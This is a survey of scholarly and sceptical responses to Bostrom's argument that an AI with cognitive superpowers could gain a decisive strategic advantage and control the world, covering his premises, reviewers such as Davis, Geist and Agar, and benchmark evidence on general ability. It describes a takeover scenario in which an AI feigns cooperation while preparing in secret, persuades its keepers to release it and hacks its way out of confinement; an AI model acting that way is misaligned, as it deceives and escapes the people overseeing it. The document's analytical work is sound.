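# Academic and sceptical responses to the claim that cognitive superpowers would give an AI control of the world

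## The list of cognitive superpowers and the argument built on it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide academic readership. In chapter 6, he supposes that such a mind exists as software and for some reason wants to take control of the world, and he thinks it probably could. He bases this on a list of six skills, each of which would count as a superpower if a system were good enough at it. Philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists, economists and technology writers have disputed the step from those skills to control, at least one of them before the book came out.

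Bostrom calls the kind of lead that would make control possible a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority in technology and other assets large enough to let one actor achieve complete domination of the world. His nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to get one. It never turned that advantage into lasting rule. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

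### The six skills

Bostrom works from a list because he doubts that any single score would help. He remarks that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, since it might be little more than a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions. He therefore picks out tasks that would matter to an agent seeking power and asks whether an imagined system has the skills to succeed at them. A cognitive superpower is a strategically important skill that a system has far beyond the human level.

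| Superpower | What the task covers | Strategic use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on enhancing cognition, improving the ways in which groups form beliefs | The system raises its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, working out how best to reach a distant goal | Reaching distant goals; overcoming intelligent opponents |
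| Social manipulation | Modelling people and societies, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting human helpers; talking its keepers into releasing it; steering states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems | Taking over computing power, money, infrastructure or military robots; escaping confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, and planning the path to them | Military force; surveillance; automated colonisation of space |
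| Economic productivity | Any skill that makes intellectual work pay | Wealth, with which to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom sets a demanding standard for "far beyond the human level". For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the system with the rivals, targets of persuasion and security experts it has to beat. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the system's ability must substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. He notes that at most one agent can therefore hold a given superpower at any time. A machine that outperforms every individual scientist, but not the scientific profession as a whole, does not have the technology research superpower. The definition thus already includes much of what the critics deny. A system with the economic productivity superpower by definition exceeds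 everyone else's combined productive ability, and the open question is how any system would come to have it.

One of Bostrom's two qualifications to the list is that an AI's skills may be uneven. Many people picture an advanced AI as a brilliant but socially inept human, and he thinks they get this picture from present-day computers and the sort of person who is good with them. An early system might fit it, being strong in mathematics and programming but weak with people. A mature system need not have the same gaps, or the ones humans would expect. He can imagine a large collective of human-like minds that has the economic productivity superpower but no great talent for strategy, or an engineering AI that designs advanced technology and has no other skill. He leaves open whether such a system could stay lopsided for any significant time.

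His other qualification is that a system strong in one skill may use it to build the rest. An AI that programs well enough could write new modules for itself, including modules for empathy or political judgement. Bostrom says such abilities are within the system's *indirect reach*, meaning that it lacks them now but can use the abilities it has to acquire them. Intelligence amplification is the obvious place to start, though he allows for others. For example, an AI that is a superb strategist might arrange for human researchers to focus on making it more intelligent.

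Bostrom's takeover scenario combines the two points. A system becomes better than its makers at improving AI, improves itself rapidly and so acquires the superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly once people can no longer stop it. He asks readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human could devise.

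### Five premises and a conclusion

The reasoning runs from a claim about minds to a claim about the world, by way of several claims that are easy to run together:

1. Scale: intelligence can rise far above the human level in one system.
2. Breadth: a system that far exceeds humans in one of the listed skills has the others or can acquire them.
3. Power: a large gain in cognitive skill brings a correspondingly large gain in power.
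4. Speed: experiments, construction and other physical processes do not slow that gain much.
5. Competition: people, institutions, firms and other AI systems cannot match or stop the leading system.

Conclusion: the first system to reach that level could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, and with it control of the world.

The list above is a reconstruction. Bostrom numbers no premises in the chapter, and other readers have divided the argument differently. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has one premise where the list has five, namely that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring every resource on Earth under its control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Davis on AI capability and motivation* in reply to one of the critics.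 The reply has five core questions, all about self-improvement. They include whether the first superintelligence will come from a system that improves itself, whether the improvements will accelerate, and whether and how fast they will spread from programming to other abilities. These questions cover scale and breadth thoroughly, but they leave out whether a very capable system would prevail over people who resist it, and a large part of the later dispute is about that.

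The conclusion is also about what a system *could* do. Bostrom leaves the question of what it would want to his next chapter, so a critic can believe that advanced AI will be benign and still accept everything in chapter 6.

Of the five premises, Bostrom asserts scale most plainly. He suggests that readers compare the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a beetle or a worm, rather than to that between a genius and everyone else. Part of his support comes from physics. In a note that MIRI quotes, he points out that current transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and that light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. He infers that a speedup of at least a millionfold is physically possible, though he grants that physics sets an upper limit.

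He is more cautious about whether a system with one superpower would have the others. Building a machine with any one of them seems to him an "AI-complete" problem, meaning one as hard as building general machine intelligence. If so, a system with one superpower is likely to have what it needs to develop the others. The text supports only "likely", because he has just described systems that might have only one.

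Bostrom also states the power premise, though rather briefly given how much depends on it. Humans dominate the Earth, he writes, because their brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals, and this makes it plausible that a much greater intelligence would be "potentially extremely powerful". He had held the view for years. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), he wrote that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful through its intellect and the technologies it could develop. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to a magazine's annual question that shares its title with his later book, he described human brain power as arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation.

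The power premise above is worded more strongly than Bostrom's own claim. It follows a review of the book by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. The review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), attributed to Bostrom the belief that a large increase in intelligence *necessarily* brings a matching increase in power. MIRI objected that Bostrom does not claim this, and MIRI is right about the text. His argument requires only that the AI gain enough power, by whatever route, before anybody else catches up. The stronger wording is still useful because it highlights an assumption that readers of the chapter can easily miss, but an objection that defeats only the word "necessarily" leaves most of the argument intact.

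Bostrom's case for speed is largely implicit. He says that superintelligent entities could invent technologies much faster than humans can, and the 2006 paper promises "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". He allows that producing new computers or manufacturing equipment would take somewhat longer than changing software, but adds that even this might be very quick by the standards of today's economic growth. Chapter 6 gives no argument that a superintelligence could avoid being slowed down by experiments. His scenario moves from design to worldwide construction "perhaps within days or weeks" without explaining why no step in between would take longer.

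He addresses competition explicitly. He writes that a superintelligence would probably reshape the Earth to suit its goals if it had no intellectual peers and people had not arranged effective safety measures beforehand. Whether it has peers depends on how long the takeoff lasts, which is his term for the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman intelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project has probably finished before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects go through it at the same time and perhaps none gets far ahead.

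Bostrom gives an example for the cases in between. The whole transition takes one year, with nine months to the point at which the system itself does most of the work of improving it and three more to strong superintelligence. One project starts six months before its nearest rival. It reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches even the nine-month point, so an ordinary lead has become an overwhelming one. Six months is a reasonable assumption. In the six arms and space technologies that Bostrom tabulates, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, the second country was between one month and sixty months behind the first. But the example works only because progress speeds up sharply near the end and because the leader uses its three months to disable the competition.

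### A system that is superhuman only at technology research

The engineering AI is a good test of how the premises fit together. Suppose a firm owns a system that is better than all the world's engineers combined at inventing and modelling new technology, but no better than an average adult at planning, persuasion, hacking and commerce. How would anyone get from there to control of the world?

The scale premise is easier to accept here, because it has to hold for only one skill. Machines already far surpass people at chess and mental arithmetic without being good at much else, though surpassing the whole engineering profession would be harder.

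The firm must then build what the system has designed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new device takes one week to design and 52 weeks to build and test. A system that designs a thousand times faster reduces the week to about ten minutes, and the total from 53 weeks to a little over 52. Without the speed premise, the firm has excellent designs but still waits about a year for a working device. The power premise requires that the working devices give their owner real military or economic superiority over states that have armies and laws. The competition premise requires that, throughout this process, nobody steals the designs, copies the products or closes the firm down.

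The breadth premise has played no part so far, and the winner is the firm. People have supplied the strategy, negotiating and purchasing, with the machine as their instrument. To take control itself, the system would need those abilities or a way to get them. It might design better chips to run on, but these would only speed up its average judgement, and someone would still have to install them. Bostrom himself doubts whether an engineering AI could truly have the technology research superpower without wider abilities, since it would have to interpret what its users want, foresee how a design behaves in practice, deal with unexpected faults and procure materials. If he is right, the narrow system in the example is either broader than described or less than superhuman at research.

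So domination by the owners of such a system requires four of the premises, and domination by the system itself requires all five. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguished a decisive strategic advantage from a "major" one, which is enough to cause a catastrophe for human society but not to rule it. An objection that defeats the competition premise, for example, may not rule out a major advantage.

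### The critics in order of date

The earliest critic considered here is the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who wrote *Thinkism* in 2008, six years before the book. He attacked only the speed premise, and accepted that machines as intelligent as humans, and probably more intelligent, could exist. He criticised a story in which an AI obtains advanced nanotechnology within days of its arrival. Bostrom later reproduced a very similar story from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2014 Davis attacked the scale, power and competition premises in his review, and the economist Robin Hanson attacked the competition premise.

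Kelly (2017) returned to the subject, this time naming Bostrom, and added objections about scale and breadth to his earlier one about speed. In the same year, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised objections about scale and power, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks raised objections about breadth and speed. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected on scale and power in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and on scale again in a 2022 public exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

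## What academic reviewers of Superintelligence accepted and disputed

Most scholars who reviewed *Superintelligence* asked whether a superintelligence would ever exist, or whether people could make it safe. Fewer asked whether it could take control of the world once it existed. Five academic reviewers differed on whether its cognitive skills would give it that control. One accepted the claim, one reported it without comment, one thought Bostrom had not settled it, and two rejected it.

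### Reviewers who did not contest the step

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016), a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, accepts one of two claims that he thinks Bostrom conflates. He accepts that if a superintelligence wanted humanity extinct, people could probably do little about it. They would be playing a complicated strategy game against a far more intelligent opponent, and even a move that looked excellent to them would probably meet an effective reply. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support this conditional claim but give no support to the other, that progress in AI will probably produce a superintelligence that wants humanity extinct and that people cannot stop.

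Agar disputes that such an opponent will appear. Agency, the capacity to form plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees, and computers have much less of it than their knowledge suggests. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first autonomous systems to be similarly clumsy. One of them might kill its operator by cutting off the oxygen to a room, but to start a nuclear war it would have to outwit the people who control the weapons. That would require a detailed practical understanding of what those people can do and what they want. Programmers would notice and correct clumsy attempts to do harm, and as the systems improved, many of them would restrain the unfriendly ones.

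Agar accepts that an AI with the full set of skills would gain power, but he disputes whether one AI would have them all and whether it would be free of competition. He argues that a system can know a great deal and still be poor at acting on it. This mainly suggests a delay, because he also expects machines to reach human levels of agency eventually. By then, programmers must have got the goals right, or other AIs must be strong enough to restrain the bad ones. The gap between knowing and acting is also the part of his case most vulnerable to progress since 2016. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) likewise disputes an earlier step in Bostrom's argument than the one from superpowers to control. It argues that his scenario needs an agent that can rapidly improve its own predictions by modifying itself, and it uses a Bayesian model of such an agent to argue that this improvement has limits.

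In *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, Thorn, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, defines a decisive strategic advantage but does not examine whether cognitive superpowers would give an AI control of the world. He concludes that Bostrom has given credible reasons to regard AI as a significant risk to humanity's future. The only ground he suggests for thinking the danger overstated is that Bostrom may overestimate the difficulty of some safety measure.

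Thorn's own objection concerns what a superintelligence would believe. Bostrom assumes a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a set of probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. He is fairly relaxed about the starting probabilities, because reasoners that differ modestly at the start will agree after enough varied evidence. Thorn replies that the reasoner also needs a rule for what counts as evidence, and that Bostrom seems to have overlooked this. A machine with good goals might still be badly deluded about the world. Thorn raises this as a safety problem, but it also affects the question of power, since a hostile machine with the same fault would plan badly.

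### Reviewers who doubted that one system would pull ahead

In his *Futures* review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) credits Bostrom with demolishing the view that people can ignore the future risks of AI. But he says the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether one system would rapidly outgrow everyone and take over. He cites three doubters, including Hanson, whose doubt is about how widely innovation spreads across an economy.

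The researcher Katja Grace questions the "crossover point", Bostrom's term for the moment when a system starts to do most of the work of improving itself. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement, so a surge of effort from the machine could bring a surge of intelligence. Brundage reports that Grace used funding for technologies as a stand-in for effort and found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding and later progress. The third doubter Brundage cites, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, thinks machines may hit a wall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. Computers might then become about as intelligent as people but with faster access to knowledge, which people might gain too. All three doubts are about whether a single project would get far ahead, not what it could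 do from there.

Edward Geist, a historian who was then a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, was much more hostile in his review for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015). He lists all six superpowers and says that the claim that machines could gain "demonic powers" requires extraordinary evidence. He cites the history of AI research as counter-evidence. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were working on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to reason about anything. It could solve any fully specified symbolic puzzle, but it was poor at practical problems, which are seldom fully specified. Simon and Newell even tried to make it improve itself. By the 1970s researchers had decided that a program's power came from its knowledge and hardly at all from its method of inference. In the 1980s they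 found that adding knowledge had a drawback too, because in the worst case the time needed to answer even a simple query grows exponentially.

Geist infers that extra processing power and data will always bring diminishing returns. He thinks this is no obstacle to human-level AI but will probably prevent an unstoppable AI from arriving suddenly. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the worst cases of a problem are just as hard for people, and Geist himself says that people get by with fallible rules of thumb. A machine with better rules of thumb could beat them without ever solving a worst case. He also grants that a superintelligence would far surpass people at inventing new concepts. His remark that neural networks did not yet reason as well as older symbolic programs was about the AI of 2015.

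One of his examples bears on whether skill leads to power. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a program called EURISKO in a national wargame tournament in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Experienced players laughed at the program's strange fleet, which then beat all of theirs by exploiting loopholes in the rules. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy. But most of the program's ideas were bad, and it could identify the bad ones only by testing them exhaustively in simulated battles. Lenat discarded the hopeless lines of inquiry and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win. EURISKO did outmanoeuvre experienced people, but in a game with complete written rules that it could simulate as often as needed.

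Geist also argues that even AIs smarter than humans could not escape the tedium of repeated research and development. This argument would hold even for a machine that had overcome every other limit he describes. Kelly makes the same objection to the speed premise.

### Davis's three objections

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Davis's review in March 2015. He calls the book's first three chapters the best survey of their subject he has seen, but finds three faulty assumptions in the rest. The first is that intelligence has a single value that can grow more or less without limit. He expects Bostrom to answer that this is only a simplification, and replies that the prediction of a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends on it.

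Davis's second objection is to the power premise, and he mostly discusses brains and animals. His third is to the assumption of what he calls virtual omnipotence. In Bostrom's scenarios, Davis writes, the machine soon has technology, social skills and powers of psychological manipulation far beyond anything known before, and it can outwit eight billion people who object to being enslaved or exterminated. Davis finds this assumption clearest in Bostrom's promises that a friendly superintelligence would virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes and, if it governed the world, would end wars and technology races.

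*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online response, points out that Davis says little about why such power is impossible. It suggests a possible reason, that no government or corporation has managed to take over the world so far. It also gives Bostrom's answer, that large human organisations lose efficiency to bureaucracy, struggle to keep trade secrets, and depend on members with their own aims, whereas the parts of an AI need not have different aims from the whole. This explains how an AI might grow larger than any company without falling apart, but not how it would overcome other organisations that fight back.

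In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis still disagrees with Bostrom about, among other things, the relationship between greater intelligence and greater power.

### Whether Davis read Bostrom correctly

In a reply posted on its website on 6 February 2015, MIRI complained that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. MIRI is right about the word "necessarily" in the power premise. The other disputed attributions are assessed below.

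| Claim that Davis attributes to Bostrom | MIRI's objection | What the texts support |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is potentially infinite | Bostrom never says so, and he mentions physical limits on information processing | There is hardly any disagreement. In a footnote, Davis replaces "infinite" with a limit set by the size of the universe |
| Intelligence has a single, one-dimensional value | Bostrom calls this a simplification and offers a many-dimensional alternative | MIRI is right about what Bostrom believes. Davis had predicted this answer, and his real complaint is that the conclusion needs the simplification |
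| A superintelligence would be virtually omnipotent and could "easily" defeat eight billion people | Bostrom claims only a decisive advantage, like the one humans have over chimpanzees | The strong words are Davis's. The passage he quotes speaks of countermeasures against "most" natural hazards. But Geist also came away thinking that Bostrom acknowledges few limits |
| Achieving intelligence is more or less easy | Bostrom never calls it easy | MIRI is right. Brundage quotes Bostrom as allowing that human-level AI may come much later than mid-century |

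Davis overstated Bostrom's confidence in several places, but correcting the wording does not remove his main objections. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* separately checks Davis's review and finds no significant misrepresentation overall, although it also says that Bostrom does not believe in a one-dimensional scale. MIRI, in turn, paraphrased Davis a little loosely. Its paraphrase includes an argument that squirrels are faster than turtles without having a decisive strategic advantage over them, but Davis's review mentions neither animal.

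### Running ten times faster

Bostrom holds that a machine as intelligent as a person would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Davis answers that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can if its user is willing to wait ten times as long. This is correct for a task with no deadline or competitor, such as proving a theorem. MIRI objects that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom.

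Speed matters more when a rival is working on the same task. Suppose, with invented figures, that two hostile states are each looking for a flaw in the other's air defences, and that human experts need 100 days to find one. A system that thinks ten times as fast would need 10 days. The slower side could also find one, but to do so first it would need a head start of more than 90 days. Davis's point that the slower side would eventually succeed doesn't help that side if its rival attacks on day 11.

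If using the flaw requires a new weapon that takes either side 300 days to build, the fast side needs 310 days in total and the slow side 400. The fast side still leads by 90 days, but the slow side takes only about 1.3 times as long and has most of a year to discover the plan, copy it or repair its defences. The slow side could also put ten teams of experts on the search at once, if the work can be divided. Where the two sides respond to each other with troops or shipments, faster thinking gives a side more time to consider each move but no extra moves.

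The online response *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* describes a similar case, in which a firm obtains a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. The response predicts that the firm would take over the world unless the potion leaked or the firm sold it to a rival. That exception is the competition premise. The prediction also does not account for the firm's dependence on customers, suppliers and courts that would still work at ordinary speed.

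MIRI thinks the speedup could be far more than tenfold. It imagines a small community of AI scientists who are no better than human ones but think a million times faster. They would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. In the example of the air defences, a millionfold speedup would shorten the search from 100 days to about nine seconds, but the 300 days of building would remain. The lead over the slow side would therefore grow only from 90 days to just under 100. The millionfold speedup gives a much larger advantage only if the system uses the time it saves to work on many other problems, and if enough of those need little building.

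MIRI partly accepts this, conceding in a note that if a discovery required a giant particle accelerator, the resources to build one might matter more than thinking speed, and people would find it easier to monitor the AI. In its main text, MIRI more boldly suggests that a person who travelled a thousand years into the past with all the knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably come to dominate that world in wealth and power. But that traveller would bring equipment that an industrial economy had already built and tested, whereas an AI with a thousand years' worth of new ideas would still have to get them made.

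### The comparison with other animals

Bostrom rests the power premise on the fact that humans came to dominate other animals with only slightly better mental faculties. But only one species has ever built a technological civilisation, and a single case cannot show how power varies with intelligence in general. The human record is consistent with power rising steadily with every gain in intelligence, but also with a single threshold, somewhere around the ability to use language and accumulate tools, beyond which further gains matter less. It also cannot show whether greater intelligence would prevail against opponents with governments, armies and laboratories, since humans have never had to overcome animals that had them.

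Davis argues that power does not grow in proportion to brain size. A small increase in brain size and complexity preceded the spectacular growth of human power, but a much larger increase, over the whole evolution of animals up to humans, brought nothing similar. He also questions Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence would be to people as people are to mice, asking, "But what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

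Davis is right that the record doesn't show power growing in steady proportion to brains, but a supporter of Bostrom can use the same facts. If large changes in brains had no enormous effect for a long period and then a small change did, another change might too, and nobody could predict which one. The record is therefore a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction.

A point Davis makes in discussing his first objection also undermines his elephant example. He says that nobody has a useful measure, or even a definition, of intelligence across animals, or knows how brain size relates to it. If so, the elephant may not be much more intelligent than the mouse, and its large brain is no evidence that greater intelligence fails to bring power. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* objects that he has confused intelligence with brain size. But the lack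 of a measure also damages Bostrom's argument, which needs the difference in intelligence between humans and other apes to be *small* when nobody can say whether it was.

MIRI answers that the gap between an advanced AI and a person need not resemble any gap between mammals. Bostrom's routes to superintelligence, such as running a mind on much faster hardware, have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains. They would also be hard for evolution to produce, so their absence from nature is weak evidence about whether engineers could build them. This is a good answer to the elephant objection. But if differences between animal brains are a poor guide to what AI could do, so is the difference between humans and apes, which was the evidence for the power premise. MIRI would then have to rest the premise on what very fast or very numerous minds could accomplish, as it tries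 to do with its example of the AI scientists.

### Cultural transmission

Bostrom attributes much of human success to accumulated culture, which slightly better mental faculties allowed people to pass on more effectively, rather than to individual cleverness alone. Katja Grace asked in 2014 why general intelligence should be the key factor, when the decisive change might have been a more specific improvement in storing and communicating information.

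Later work on cultural evolution illustrates her alternative. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) use the idea of a "collective brain" and describe how political, legal and scientific institutions help groups process information and make better decisions. On this view, a modern engineer is far more powerful than a hunter-gatherer with an equally good brain because the engineer has inherited other people's discoveries. Transmission alone is not enough either. Elephants and killer whales also pass on learned behaviour, but neither has the anatomy to make much use of fire or farming.

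If Grace's suggestion is right, the comparison with other animals no longer shows that one extremely intelligent mind would be extremely powerful. Such a mind might be like a very gifted person born before writing. AI could still be dangerous, because software is unusually good at sharing knowledge, which Grace thinks may have mattered. MIRI mentions that Bostrom counts duplicability and memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. A million copies that pooled everything they learned could build up a culture, and quickly if they also thought fast. The threat would then come from a population, and it would grow with the number of computers the copies could run on.

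An AI trained on human writing would also start with much of the knowledge humans have accumulated, which no other species could read. That would make its stored knowledge equal to civilisation's, but not greater. Even MIRI attributes humans' advantage over chimpanzees to both "intelligence and accumulated knowledge". Unlike chimpanzees, who had no comparable store of knowledge, the people who might have to resist an AI would have the same libraries it learned from.

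## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit

Bostrom's argument needs a mind that is far better than people at certain tasks (the scale premise), and a way for a mind that is far better at one of them to become good at the rest (the breadth premise). The best-known attack on both is the 2017 essay in which Kelly calls superhuman AI a myth and sets five "heresies" against it. The fifth, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, is about speed. The other four contain several claims that critics often run together:

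- Intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank all minds on one scale.
- No mind is fully general.
- A specialised system beats a general one at the specialist's own task.
- Intelligence has an upper limit, and people may already be close to it.

A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Only a limit on intelligence close to the human level would by itself rule out a machine that far exceeds people at all six of Bostrom's skills.

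### Minds that nobody can rank

Kelly names eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, and asks how anyone would rank them by intelligence. He knows of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours. A calculator is similarly better than people at arithmetic but not at other tasks. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

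Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To reduce that to one number, somebody would have to list every type of task, decide how much each should count and combine the results. One set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give it a very different score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman in some areas, worse than people in others, and prone to mistakes few people would make.

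The choice of weights affects which of two minds ranks higher only if each is better than the other at something. Suppose, with invented marks out of ten, that a person scores 5 for hacking and 5 for persuasion, while system A scores 9 and 3. If the two skills count equally, A averages 6 and beats the person. If persuasion counts three times as much as hacking, A averages 4.5 and falls below the person's 5. System B, with 9 and 8, beats the person under any weighting because it is ahead in both skills. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is like B. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that an AI can be radically non-human and still be compared with people on reasoning, planning or scientific ability.

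Kelly's argument therefore also depends on nobody building a system like B, and he claims that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. After 200 years, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do.

Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* offers a rival analogy, in which a nineteenth-century sceptic hears of a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations, and asks why anyone would combine such different abilities. The sceptic would have been right to warn engineers that each task was hard, but wrong about where their work would lead. Neither analogy settles what will happen with AI. Kelly's standard is also higher than the argument requires, because a machine that could not dance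 or change a nappy might still have all six skills on Bostrom's list.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an all-round superintelligence is unlikely. They think AI will much more probably far surpass people in some areas and keep weaknesses in others. How reassuring this is depends on which weaknesses remain. Poor manual dexterity would matter little to a system with human helpers, but an inability to predict what people will do could ruin any plan to overpower them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by its oddest errors. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a machine's high score on an IQ test does not show that it has the wider abilities the same score might suggest in a person.

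### Pinker's gadgets and the g factor

Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single substance. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he calls it "a contraption of gadgets", a collection of modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. He argues that people are equipped to find food, win friends and bring up children, but that other problems need other knowledge, which a mind has to gather by engaging with the world one domain at a time.

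Even if intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, as Pinker argues, an AI could still excel at all six skills. He describes the human mind the same way, and people can plan, persuade and do chemistry. His view is a stronger objection to what Bostrom calls indirect reach, the ability of a system with one superpower to acquire the others. If programming and persuasion share no mechanism, being excellent at programming would not make an AI persuasive. It could write itself a persuasion module, but it would still need a source of information about people.

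Pinker's evidence from AI is now dated. He described the systems of the 2010s as idiot savants, and cited a program that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac". He also knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, a concept he found barely coherent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind that such a system could arrive within the coming years. They also describe current chatbots as much broader than chess programs, though still weak at some tasks adults find basic.

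People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called *g*. Pinker accepts that *g* is real and useful. In 2022, Sarah Constantin asked him why it should not also make sense well beyond the highest level seen in humans. In his reply, which Aaronson published, Pinker calls *g* "completely irrelevant to AI". He argues that it measures differences among people within the narrow range they occupy, much as a magazine's overall rating measures differences among cars. A car with a powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but that correlation does not explain how engines work or how to build a supervehicle.

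The psychological literature gives Pinker some support. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a single capacity that causes that regularity. The regularity is well established, and one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. But the same regularity could also arise if different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. For example, if people had a hundred small abilities and each test used thirty of them, scores would be positively correlated without any general ability. So *g* does not prove that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers could increase.

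### How closely AI skills rise together

Researchers can now ask the same question about AI systems by comparing their scores across a set of tests, as they do with people's. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many such tests, or benchmarks, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between systems. A single sum would capture nearly all of that variation if the ranking on one test predicted the ranking on every other, but only a little if the tests had nothing in common.

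*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) report similar analyses, and Krakauer reports one that corrects for release dates.

| Analysis | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023; models with at least eight scores | About half |
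| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A data set named WILD | Almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

These figures come from different tests and methods, so the differences between them mean little. All four are high, partly because AI models improve at most things from one year to the next, which makes their scores rise together even if the skills have nothing else in common. Among schoolchildren of all ages, the taller ones likewise know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark and still found a strong common factor. Epoch AI found that the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models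 is 0.73, and nearly as high between different categories of test (0.68) as within one (0.79), but it warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such numbers.

The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer finds that, on four benchmarks, it explains 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The later group contains only four models, so he treats the result as provisional. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another that found one.

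Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in its analysis. Some models are good at long tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that best fit this pattern are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made them this way on purpose, by concentrating on coding.

The common factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models, since work on coding did not make them exceptional at mathematics.

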